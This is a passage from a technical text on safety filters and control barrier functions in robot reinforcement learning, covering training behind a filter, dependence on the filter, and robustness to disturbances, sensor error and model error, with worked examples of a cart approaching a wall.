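How the filter takes part in training depends on whether the learning algorithm can use data from other policies. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the stored actions came from the current policy. PPO's update uses the ratio of a stored action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

Suppose the policy draws its eastward speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The 0.5 m/s that the filter lets through is five standard deviations from the mean, so the policy would almost never propose it. Moving the mean 0.01 m/s towards 0.5 m/s raises the probability density at 0.5 m/s by 64%, compared with about 10% at a more typical proposal of 0.9 m/s. Storing u_safe can therefore produce large, erratic updates based on actions that the policy didn't choose.

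For on-policy algorithms, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the proposed action with the reward and next state produced by the filtered action. This treats the filter as part of the environment. In the training data, for example, a command of 1.0 m/s towards a nearby obstacle moves the robot at only 0.5 m/s.

*Off-policy* algorithms, such as *soft actor-critic* (SAC), store past experience in a *replay buffer* and can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. They can therefore train on either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic learns to associate outcomes with actions the robot never took.

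A critic trained on proposals can still be accurate. It predicts what will happen if the policy proposes an action with this filter in place, so its predictions become wrong only if someone changes or removes the filter. A critic trained on executed actions has no data on unsafe actions, so its predictions for them are unreliable. Markgraf and colleagues note that the algorithm must also filter the next action when it calculates this second critic's training targets.

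Krasowski and colleagues compared four kinds of record on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane:

- the proposed action;
- the proposed action with a penalty;
- the safe action;
- both the proposed action with a penalty and the safe action, as separate records.

The experiments used five learning algorithms, some on-policy and some off-policy, with ten random seeds each. One filter replaced an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, as a CBF filter does, and another replaced it with a random safe action.

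With both filters, storing the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The reward also exceeded the average of the unfiltered learners. Storing the safe action helped with the nearest-action filter but hurt with random substitution, particularly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that random substitution changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have produced the stored action itself. They recommend using the penalty wherever possible and storing the safe action only for off-policy algorithms. Their evidence comes from this quadrotor and a pendulum, both small systems.

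A single training system can use both kinds of learning. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy with PPO on the proposed actions, with no safety term in the reward. It trains the filter, a backup policy and a separate safety critic off-policy from a replay buffer, which keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so that these networks keep training on them as the task policy changes. RL-CBF, covered in a later section, instead adds a learned estimate of earlier corrections to each proposal before filtering it.

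### Training a quadrotor behind a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, in a figure-eight in five seconds. They made the position limits 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would exceed them.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a *predictive* filter, not a CBF. At each step it plans 20 steps (0.4 s) ahead and looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that still lets the drone reach a known safe region. This resembles the backup barrier, except that an optimiser computes a new escape manoeuvre at each step. The researchers argue that their changes to training would work with any safety filter, including a CBF, but they tested only the predictive filter.

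The method changes training in three ways: the filter overrides unsafe actions, the learner is penalized according to the squared size of the filter's correction, and every episode starts from a state that the filter can protect. The third change is useful because a random starting state can satisfy all the limits and still make a violation unavoidable, like the cart 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s. To avoid such starts, the program draws a random state, checks whether the filter's planning problem has a solution, and draws again if it doesn't.

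Each version was trained five times with PPO and tested from 100 safe starting states. The reward depends only on how closely the drone follows the path, and the maximum total is 250. The comparison policies were trained without any of the three changes, some with a fixed penalty for violations.

| Result | No filter or penalty in training | No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | All three changes, α = 1 | All three changes, α = 10 | All three changes, α = 100 |
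|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, filter on in the test | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 | 202.4 |
| Total reward, filter off in the test | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 | 202.3 |
| Rate of change of commands, filter on | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Time per training step (ms) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 12.6 |

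The clearest benefit is fewer constraint violations during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it couldn't otherwise find a solution. With the filter on, no policy violated a constraint in the final tests.

The gain in reward is much less certain. The best filtered version scored 214.1 and the best policy trained without a filter scored 210.3, each with a spread of about 14 either way. The filtered version with α = 10 needed fewer steps to pass a total reward of 200, while the fastest-learning unfiltered version needed 1.8 times as many. But each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so the filtered version took nearly three times as long to reach that reward. The trade-off would be better on a physical robot, where experience is hard to collect and the robot can't move faster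 than real time.

For the hardware tests, policies were trained in a more detailed simulator and each was flown five times on a physical Crazyflie. No learning took place on the hardware. The policy trained with all three changes and α = 1 scored 316.1 out of a possible 375. The plain baseline scored 263.5, but a baseline with a fixed penalty of 1 for each violation scored 311.7 and gave smoother commands. A violation penalty alone therefore achieved most of the first policy's 20% improvement over the plain baseline.

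The predictive filter's guarantee assumes that the error in its one-step predictions stays below a known bound. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors as large as 0.1267 on the hardware, but they considered the extreme values outliers and set the bound at 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The proof therefore doesn't cover the largest errors they had already measured.

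### Policies that depend on the filter

A common objection to filtering during training is that the policy may become dependent on the filter. In the table, for example, the total reward with α = 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the filter was off. Action aliasing is a likely explanation, since a policy that is only lightly penalized for corrections can keep proposing unsafe actions.

With α = 10, the average reward didn't change when the filter was off, although it varied far more between runs. A larger penalty can therefore remove much of the policy's dependence on the filter. But every version still violated the constraints at times without the filter, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that it should stay on.

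Yang and colleagues wanted to remove it. Their robot is a humanoid with limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state, and both make a filter hard to run during operation. Their method, CBF-RL, uses the closed-form CBF filter in simulated training and adds this term to the reward:

r_CBF = min(a·u_RL − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_RL − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here a and b are the same as in the closed-form filter. The first term penalizes the proposal by the amount it misses the constraint. The second falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by σ. For our robot near the obstacle, the first term is −0.5 and, with σ = 0.5, the second is about −0.63.

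The first test of CBF-RL used a simulated robot that sets its velocity directly and has to reach a goal among obstacles. The reward multiplied r_CBF by 100, while progress towards the goal added at most 20 per step, so a correction weighted this heavily would outweigh any progress the robot could make in that step. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
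|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without safety measures. Adding the reward term removed most of this dependence on the filter. The reward term alone did almost as well as the two together (91.9% versus 92.7%), and the gap is small enough to be chance. The filter's benefit was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the robot's velocity. Without a filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

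Their discretisation theorem, whose bound appeared in the previous section, justifies using the continuous-time filter in a simulator that moves in steps. The proof begins with one step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − βΔt)h(present state) − μ

where μ is again the limit on the straight-line error. If we write ρ for 1 − βΔt and repeat the inequality, the errors add up to at most

μ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = μ/(1 − ρ) = μ/(βΔt)

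This is the last term of the bound. The theorem assumes that the robot adopts the filtered velocity exactly and stays within some closed and bounded region. It does not cover a policy running without the filter. In the undisturbed test, such a policy failed in 73 of the 1,000 layouts even after training with both measures.

For the humanoid, a Unitree G1, they used simple barriers on a few quantities instead of modelling the entire body. One barrier is the distance from the robot to an obstacle, and another is the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair riser. The policy controls 12 joints in the lower body. They trained the policy in simulation, then ran it on the robot without a filter or further training.

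The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity commands pointed at them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the CBF changes, it caught its feet on these stairs and stumbled. The demonstrations are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the hardware. For the stairs, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on foot force, so the barrier may not explain the entire difference.

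### Whether a filter has to reduce performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't limit what a policy can eventually achieve, although many researchers expect filters to do so. They call a filter *perfect* if it always outputs a safe action and never changes one that is already safe. An action is safe if every next state it could lead to is in the largest control invariant set, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe forever.

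The proof compares two problems. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose any action, and the filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones before the robot acts. The robot can therefore execute the same set of actions in every state in both problems, so the best achievable reward is also the same. It follows that a policy within some margin of the best in the filtered problem is, when run with its filter, within the same margin of the best safe policy. This holds even if the filter doesn't choose the nearest safe action.

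The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the largest control invariant set, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. The learning algorithm must be one that converges, and its convergence conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold with the filter in place. The theorem covers what the algorithm converges to but not how quickly it converges.

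The assumption of a perfect filter is by far the most demanding, because it requires knowing every possible next state, which is impossible for a robot with an uncertain model. Even with an exact model, a CBF filter usually isn't perfect. Suppose the cart from the previous section is 0.5 m from the wall and holds each speed for half a second. A perfect filter would let it move at 1 m/s and stop just as it reached the wall. The CBF filter with β = 1 per second allows only 0.5 m/s. The argument still applies to this filter, but guarantees only the best reward among policies that use the actions the filter permits. How much reward this loses depends on the task.

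Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, on the two-wheeled robot described earlier. In one task the robot drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it follows a circle quickly inside four walls. They trained the task policies using SAC with two filters, neither of which is a CBF. One uses a neural network's estimate of whether a state is safe, and the other simulates a fallback manoeuvre up to 100 steps ahead. They compared the filtered policies with unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode, and with *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), an on-policy method that limits expected cost.

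Over five random seeds, the simulation-based filter had no violations in either task. The neural-network filter had some, but fewer than either method without a filter. Rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the other methods, and the simulation-based filter gave the highest reward on the circle task. The agent also learned fastest with that filter on the circle task, probably because high speeds near the walls make unsafe exploration common without a filter.

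These counts cover only the task training, which lasted 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. Learning the fallback policy took another 2 million simulated steps. One filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so a designer may not have to repeat those steps for each task. But these experiments don't show how to obtain such a filter for a physical robot without a simulator.

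### Chattering and excessive caution

*Chattering* occurs when the policy keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back, which makes the commands jerky. In the quadrotor simulation, a policy trained without a filter or penalty had a command-change score of 16.4 once the filter was turned on. Training with all three changes reduced this to 7.5 with α = 1 and 3.0 with α = 100.

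However, the filter may not be the main reason for the improvement. A policy trained without one, but with a violation penalty of 1, scored 3.2. Strong penalties of either kind seem to smooth the flight by keeping the policy away from the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reduced chattering for all policies by having the filter account for the corrections for two steps at once during testing. The theorem of Oh and colleagues is only partly reassuring about chattering, because a policy that is optimal with a perfect filter can still chatter if the reward does not account for jerky commands.

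Both the penalty and the filter can make the agent cautious. In the quadrotor simulation, raising the penalty parameter α from 1 to 100 lowered the total reward from 214.1 to 202.4 with the same filter. An overly strict filter can do more damage. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may leave a vehicle able only to stand at the side of the road.

They also point out that the nearest safe action lies on the edge of what the filter permits and often leads to a state with few safe actions left. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the robot with almost no choice. In their tests, random substitution earned more reward than nearest-action filtering and intervened less often. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the nearest-action calculation without a solution. They generally don't recommend nearest-action filtering unless the designer already has a CBF or a predictive controller.

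A CBF with a small β gives the robot a wider safety margin near the boundary but rules out more actions that would have been safe. Model uncertainty makes β harder to choose. For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require the filter's model to cover everything the real system might do, and covering more possibilities means fewer actions can pass the filter.

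## What model error, wind and sensor noise do to the guarantee

The proof that a barrier filter keeps a robot safe assumed a disturbance of zero. With the disturbance d back in the equations, the safety margin h changes at the rate

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + h_x·d

Here L_f h and L_g h come from the nominal model, and h_x is the list of slopes of h, one for each state variable. The product h_x·d is the rate at which the disturbance alone changes the margin. The condition that a disturbed robot has to meet is therefore

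L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + h_x·d ≥ −βh(x)

As Cheng and colleagues point out, nobody can check this condition in practice, because d is unknown. An ordinary filter leaves the last term on the left out. It then enforces safety for a robot that obeys the nominal equations exactly, and no such robot exists. For the real robot, the filter ensures only that

dh/dt ≥ −βh + h_x·d

If the disturbance pushes towards danger, h_x·d is negative and h can fall through zero.

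### A push from behind

The cart again approaches a wall at a commanded speed, with β = 1 per second and a filter that acts every half second. An effect the model omits, such as a slight slope, now adds 0.25 m/s to its speed. We treat the wall as a line on the floor that the cart can cross, so that we can see where it would end up. The policy still proposes 1 m/s at every step.

| Time (s) | Distance h (m) | Speed after filter (m/s) | Real speed (m/s) |
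|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 2.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3.0 | −0.188 | −0.188 | 0.063 |

At the line, the filter commands the cart to stop, but the push keeps it moving. Beyond the line, the filter commands a reverse speed that increases with the cart's distance past the line. The cart settles 0.25 m past the line, where a reverse command of 0.25 m/s cancels the push.

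Under a steady push of d metres per second, the cart comes to rest at h = −d/β. With β = 4 per second, it would stop only 6 cm past the line, but the filter would have to act more than four times a second.

### Input-to-state safety

The same calculation works for any barrier if the disturbance can lower h by at most D per second. Then dh/dt ≥ −βh − D, which we can rewrite as

d/dt (h + D/β) ≥ −β(h + D/β)

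This is the ordinary barrier condition with h + D/β in place of h, so the earlier two-line proof applies unchanged. If the robot starts with h ≥ −D/β, h never falls below −D/β. The filter therefore still keeps the robot inside a set, but that set is larger than the one the designer specified, by an amount the designer can compute.

This property is called *input-to-state safety*. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) developed it for control barrier functions after safety failures in earlier experiments. In one, small sensing errors took vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes. In another, delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions between quadrotors. The usual workaround was to add a buffer, but no theory existed for calculating its size.

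The number D has to limit the disturbance's effect on h, which can be much larger than the disturbance itself. Kolathaya and Ames give an example with a single state variable:

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the safe set x ≤ 2

Without a disturbance, the command u = 0 is safe because x shrinks towards zero. If a disturbance adds a constant 1 to the command, the state grows at a rate of 2 at x = 2, and the growth speeds up as x rises. The disturbance enters through x², so no single D covers its effect at every x. Starting from x = 2, the state goes to infinity in about 0.7 units of time.

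Their remedy is to demand more of the action where the disturbance has more leverage. If the disturbance adds to the commands, it reaches h through L_g h, just as the commands do. So the filter requires

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −βh(x) + κ‖L_g h(x)‖²

where κ is a positive number that sets the strength of the extra caution. A disturbance of size at most δ can lower h at a rate of up to ‖L_g h‖δ. Completing the square gives

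κ‖L_g h‖² − ‖L_g h‖δ ≥ −δ²/(4κ)

so the worst net effect is δ²/(4κ), however large L_g h becomes. The guaranteed set is h ≥ −δ²/(4κβ). In the runaway example, with κ = β = 1 and a disturbance of 1, this means x ≤ 2.25. The designer doesn't need to know δ to run the filter, only to calculate how far outside the safe set the robot could go.

### Choosing how much caution to add

For the cart, L_g h = −1, and the extra term lowers the speed limit from βh to βh − κ. The push of 0.25 m/s then has these effects, with β = 1 per second:

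| κ | Guaranteed limit on h (m) | Where the cart settles (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.25 | −0.063 | 0.000 |
| 1 | −0.016 | 0.750 |

A designer who raised κ until the guarantee was within 2 cm of the wall would have a cart that stops 75 cm away.

*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off in a simulated system with two state variables and a disturbance that swings between −3 and 3. Without extra caution, the system repeatedly leaves the safe set. With κ = 1, the guaranteed limit is h ≥ −2.25, and the system still sometimes leaves the safe set. With κ = 10, the limit tightens to h ≥ −0.225 and the system stays inside, but the average value of h rises to about 11, compared with 1 for the original controller.

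Alan and colleagues therefore let κ depend on h. κ can be large near the boundary and smaller further inside, and a version of the guarantee still holds as long as κ never increases with h. The cart could then slow by 0.25 m/s at the wall and by almost nothing two metres away.

Alan, Taylor and He (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, applied the idea to a real heavy truck driving without a trailer. Unmodelled disturbances in the truck's actuators affected the barrier's guarantee. The researchers measured these disturbances and used the measurements to design a robust controller, which they report kept the truck safe without giving up performance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to humanoids whose motors don't deliver exactly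 the commanded input.

The guarantee has two limits. First, a disturbance may push the robot outside the safe set, so the barrier condition must also hold for some distance beyond it, and h needs a useful slope there. Second, a large enough disturbance makes the guaranteed set too large to be useful. If that set extends 3 m past a wall, for example, a cart can stay inside it and still hit the wall.

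### A wrong gain can be harmless

The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. Suppose there is no push, but the cart moves at 1.5 times the commanded speed. At 1 m/s this error is twice as large as the push of 0.25 m/s. The filter still limits the command to βh, so

dh/dt ≥ −1.5βh

and h decays exponentially without reaching zero. The cart approaches the wall faster than the designer intended but doesn't hit it. The error is proportional to the command, and the command shrinks to nothing at the wall.

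Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an error *vanishing* if it falls to zero as the system reaches the boundary of the safe set, and show that the set stays invariant under vanishing errors that are small enough outside the set. For an error that doesn't vanish, such as the steady push, they prove only that the system stays near a larger set, which grows with the error, provided the error is sufficiently small.

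The wrong gain matters if the filter updates the speed only at intervals. With β = 1 per second, a cart that matches the model could hold each speed for up to a second without crossing the line, but the fast cart could do so for only two-thirds of a second.

Motors that deliver less than the commanded speed also matter if staying safe requires a nonzero command at the boundary. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the cart towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, and the model includes the belt. At the boundary, the filter correctly commands the cart to reverse at 0.3 m/s. If the motors deliver only 80% of that, the cart still drifts forwards at 0.06 m/s and settles 7.5 cm past the boundary.

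One way to handle such errors is to assume the real input lies between two known multiples of the command, for example 0.8 and 1.2. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) builds a barrier condition for this kind of uncertainty and tests it on the steering of a simulated vehicle. The cart's filter would have to keep even 1.2 times the command below the speed limit.

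### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

Overrated brakes are more dangerous than a wrong gain on speed. Suppose the cart's command is its acceleration, and the model assumes that it can brake at 6 m/s² when the real limit is 4 m/s². The distance left after an emergency stop is, according to the model,

h_B = h − v²/12

The model predicts that the cart can stop from 3 m/s in 0.75 m, but the real cart needs 1.125 m. A cart moving at 3 m/s, 0.75 m from the wall, has h_B = 0 and so counts as safe, but it will hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The error is worst on the boundary because the filter needs full braking there.

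Whether the cart gets into such a state depends partly on β. With β = 1 per second, the filter starts to slow a cart travelling at 3 m/s when it is 3.75 m from the wall. It never commands more than 3 m/s² of braking, which the real brakes can supply, so the error in the braking model goes unnoticed. With β = 10 per second, braking starts only 1.05 m from the wall and a collision is certain. The smaller β does not help if an obstacle comes into view 0.8 m ahead. A run of successful tests with a small β is therefore weak evidence that the braking model is right.

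The safe set has to be based on the braking that the cart can count on, which here means h_B = h − v²/8. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes the general requirement in its definition of a robust barrier, which says that every state in the set must have an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition despite the disturbance. If a barrier meets this requirement, a controller can keep the robot in the set. A converse holds under additional conditions, as it does without disturbances.

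Wind shrinks the safe set further. If the 2.5 m/s² wind from Kalaria and colleagues' simulations could blow towards the wall at any time, brakes of 4 m/s² would guarantee only 1.5 m/s² of deceleration, and a stop from 3 m/s would take 3 m. Brakes of 2 m/s² couldn't hold the cart against that wind at all, so no distance from the wall would be safe.

### A distance sensor that reads 5 cm too far

Sensor error makes the filter evaluate its equations at the wrong state. Suppose the cart's sensor overestimates its distance from the wall by 5 cm. The filter limits the speed to β(h + 0.05), so

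dh/dt ≥ −β(h + 0.05)

and the cart settles 5 cm past the line. Here β cancels out. A larger β makes the cart arrive sooner but doesn't change where it stops. If the same cart also has a push of 0.25 m/s, it ends up 30 cm past the line with β = 1 per second and about 11 cm past with β = 4. No value of β brings it closer than 5 cm.

A large β also passes more sensor noise on to the motors. A reading that flickers by 5 cm either way makes the speed limit flicker by 0.05 m/s with β = 1 per second and by 0.2 m/s with β = 4. Fast flicker around the true value has little effect on where the cart stops, because the cart's motion averages it out, but an error that persists from one reading to the next shifts the stopping point.

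The effect of a sensor error also depends on how steeply h changes with the measured quantity. For the cart with 4 m/s² brakes, reading a speed of 3 m/s as 2.7 m/s shortens the calculated stopping distance by 21 cm.

### A barrier condition for uncertain measurements

Ideally, the filter would choose an action that is safe in every state the sensors can't rule out. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write down this condition but note that it can be hard to verify and may not fit into a fast optimisation. They replace it with a stricter condition that uses only the estimated state x̂ and a known limit ε on the estimate's error:

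L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(ℓ_f + ℓ_h + ℓ_g‖u‖) ≥ −βh(x̂)

The constants ℓ_f, ℓ_h and ℓ_g are the fastest rates at which L_f h, βh and L_g h can change with the state. Multiplying each constant by ε gives the largest possible error in the filter's value for that term. If the estimated state is within ε of the true state, an action that passes this test also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state.

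For the cart with speed commands, ℓ_f and ℓ_g are zero and ℓ_h = β, so the condition becomes

u ≤ β(ĥ − ε)

where ĥ is the measured distance. With ε = 5 cm, the filter subtracts 5 cm from every reading. The cart stops at the wall if the sensor reads 5 cm too far, 5 cm short if the sensor is accurate, and 10 cm short if it reads 5 cm too near.

Most robots need a larger margin than this because ℓ_g isn't zero. The term ℓ_g‖u‖ grows with the size of the command, even when the command is to move away from danger. For the robot that sets its velocity directly, next to a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, ℓ_g is 2 per metre because the direction of "away" changes as the robot moves around the obstacle. Close to the obstacle, the condition has a solution only if ε is less than 0.5 m. With a larger error, the robot might be on the other side of the obstacle from its estimated position, and moving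 "away" could take it into the obstacle.

Dean and colleagues use this method to derive the largest admissible error for any barrier. If the error exceeds it at some state, no action passes the test there. The filter also loses its closed-form solution, because ‖u‖ turns the quadratic program into a *second-order cone program*, which is harder but which standard solvers can still handle. They note that when no solution exists, designers often let the filter violate the constraint at a heavy penalty, so its action may not be safe.

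In the first simulated test, 0.2 was subtracted from the measured pitch angle of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The Segway left its safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter.

The second test used pitch and position estimates from a learning algorithm trained on 800 labelled camera images. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway safe. The error limit was 0.2, but the largest error in that run was 0.201. The researchers also estimated the constants ℓ by sampling a grid, which can miss the steepest slope if it lies between grid points. The proof therefore doesn't fully cover the simulation, though the comparison between the two filters is still informative.

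The admissible error also indicates where a learned sensor needs more training data. In one model, the error at a state shrinks as the number of nearby training examples grows, so the designer should collect more examples at states that tolerate little error.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the method with backup manoeuvres and demonstrated it on a physical Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes a known error limit for each state variable, though the limit may vary with the state and over time.

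### Leaving room for the worst disturbance

The simplest protection against wind and model error is to assume the worst at every moment. If the disturbance is never larger than d_max, the filter can require

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − ‖h_x‖d_max ≥ −βh(x)

*Robust safety design for strict-feedback nonlinear systems* (Rehman, Labbadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from this form. The true rate of change of h is at least as large as the left side, so the original safe set is invariant again and the robot doesn't need a larger one.

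For the cart, the speed limit becomes βh − d_max. With β = 1 per second and d_max = 0.25 m/s, a cart under a push of 0.25 m/s stops at the wall. If a cautious designer sets d_max to 0.5 m/s instead, the same cart stops 0.25 m short, and with no push it stops 0.5 m short. In general, the wasted distance is the difference between the assumed and actual push, divided by β.

The worst-case condition also wastes room because it treats every disturbance as if it pointed straight at the obstacle. Wind blowing along a wall therefore requires as much clearance as wind blowing into it. And d_max has to cover the strongest gust at all times, even on calm days, because the guarantee can fail if the limit is too low. Rehman and colleagues warn that a constant limit on a varying disturbance can make the filter too conservative and reduce performance. According to *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control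 Barrier Certificate* (2025), a worst-case design may also respond to danger later than one that uses the true model, and so need more conservative commands to stay safe.

The condition also gets harder to use when the disturbance and the action affect different parts of the motion. If the action is the cart's acceleration, a conveyor belt changes the cart's distance from the wall directly, but braking changes it only through the cart's speed. Engineers call such a disturbance *unmatched*. Kolathaya and Ames assume a matched disturbance, which adds to the commands. Cheng and colleagues allow disturbances that don't add to the commands, but assume that the disturbance and the action first appear in the same derivative of h.

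### Barriers that don't need a limit in advance

Since good limits are hard to find, some recent designs try to do without them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, add a term that grows without limit near the boundary:

dh/dt ≥ −βh + c/h

where c is a small positive constant. Close enough to the boundary, c/h outweighs any bounded disturbance, whatever its size. With β = 1 per second and c = 0.01, the cart settles 10 cm from the wall without a push, 3.5 cm from it with a push of 0.25 m/s and 1.9 cm from it with a push of 0.5 m/s. It gives up much less room than the worst-case filter and never reaches the wall.

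However, the filter commands the cart to reverse faster as it nears the wall, at about 1 m/s from 1 cm away and 10 m/s from 1 mm. At h = 0 the formula is undefined. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ), where σ is a small constant, but they say the choice of σ should be guided by the known limit on the disturbance, so a practical version still needs that limit. The thin buffer also offers little protection against sensor error. If the sensor overestimated the distance by 5 cm, the cart under the 0.25 m/s push would end up 1.5 cm past the line. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from two simulations, one of them an adaptive cruise control problem.

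*Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) also describes a version that needs no knowledge of the disturbance, and another that uses a known bound. It extends both versions to unmatched disturbances and to constraints of any relative degree. As with Wang and colleagues' barrier, a guarantee against disturbances of unknown size can hold only if the robot has enough power to counter them.

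### What caution costs a learning robot

Stopping 25 cm short may be tolerable for a robot that only repeats a known task, but the lost distance can matter more during training. Suppose the cart earns its reward by reaching a mark 0.3 m from the wall. With an assumed push of 0.5 m/s and β = 1 per second, it reaches the mark when the real push is 0.25 m/s, but with no push it always stops 0.5 m from the wall. Whatever speed the policy then proposes, the cart never earns the reward, so the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

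An overly cautious filter also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would justify relaxing it. A robot that never drives fast near an obstacle collects no data on how far it skids there. Cheng and colleagues make this criticism of filters that learn a model of the error and allow for its uncertainty. With little data, the uncertainty is large, so the filter is strict and the agent can't explore efficiently.

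Sometimes the margin leaves no permitted action. Suppose a robot that sets its velocity directly has to pass between two walls, and the filter accounts for drift of up to 0.5 m/s in either direction. With β = 1 per second, the two constraints together require at least 1 m of clearance. In a gap with 0.8 m of clearance, every sideways command violates at least one constraint, so the quadratic program has no solution. If the assumed maximum drift were 0.25 m/s, 0.5 m of clearance would be enough.

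Even in the narrower gap, the robot can keep itself off whichever wall it is about to touch if it can move at 0.5 m/s. A larger β would make the program solvable, but would also require a faster filter and pass on more sensor noise.

A training run needs a rule for what to do when the filter cannot satisfy the safety constraint. If the filter relaxes the constraint, the guarantee no longer holds, as happened at times with the quadrotor of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. If the filter switches to a backup manoeuvre or ends the episode, the robot may be safe but learns little about narrow passages. In either case, a policy penalised for the filter's corrections has a reason to avoid such passages, even when the shortest route to the goal runs through one.

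Using one fixed limit on the disturbance everywhere and at all times is wasteful. A residual model can learn the part of the disturbance that repeats, and an observer can estimate the rest as it happens, though this amplifies noise. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such an estimate on an industrial arm. The safety filter then needs a margin only for the estimate's error, which can be far smaller than the disturbance.

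## Learning the model's error from data

A robot can measure its model's error every time it moves, and use the measurements to predict the error later.

### Measuring the residual

Two successive states and the command between them give one measurement of the error:

y = (x_next − x)/Δt − f̂(x) − ĝ(x)u

The first term is the measured rate of change, and the rest subtracts the nominal model's prediction. If the cart receives a command of 1 m/s for half a second and moves 0.625 m, the model's prediction is 0.125 m short, so y is 0.25 m/s towards the wall.

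A *residual model* is a function d̂(x) fitted to many such measurements. The filter adds it to the nominal model:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + h_x·d̂(x) ≥ −βh(x)

After this correction, only the remaining error can break the guarantee. With β = 1 per second, a cart under a push of 0.25 m/s settles 25 cm past the line if its filter does not account for the push. If the residual model predicts 0.20 m/s of that push, the cart settles 5 cm past the line.

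The measurements of y are noisy because calculating them divides the errors in the position readings by the time step. If each position reading can be wrong by 1 cm, y can be wrong by 4 cm/s over a half-second step and by 2 m/s over a step of 0.01 s. A single short step therefore gives a poor estimate of the model's error, and the fit has to average over many.

The designer also has to choose which variables the residual depends on. For the cart that moves at 1.5 times the commanded speed, the error is half the command, so a function of distance alone can only capture the error for the commands the cart happened to receive at each distance. If the data near the wall come from driving forwards at 1 m/s, the fitted residual is 0.5 m/s towards the wall, and the cart stops half a metre short. If they come from reversing at 0.2 m/s, the fitted residual is 0.1 m/s away from the wall, and the cart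 settles 10 cm past the line, even though the speed error was harmless before the correction.

The remedy is to model the error as d̂_f(x) + d̂_g(x)u and fit both functions. The sum is still linear in u, so the filter remains a quadratic program, but the robot now has to try different commands in similar states.

### Gaussian processes

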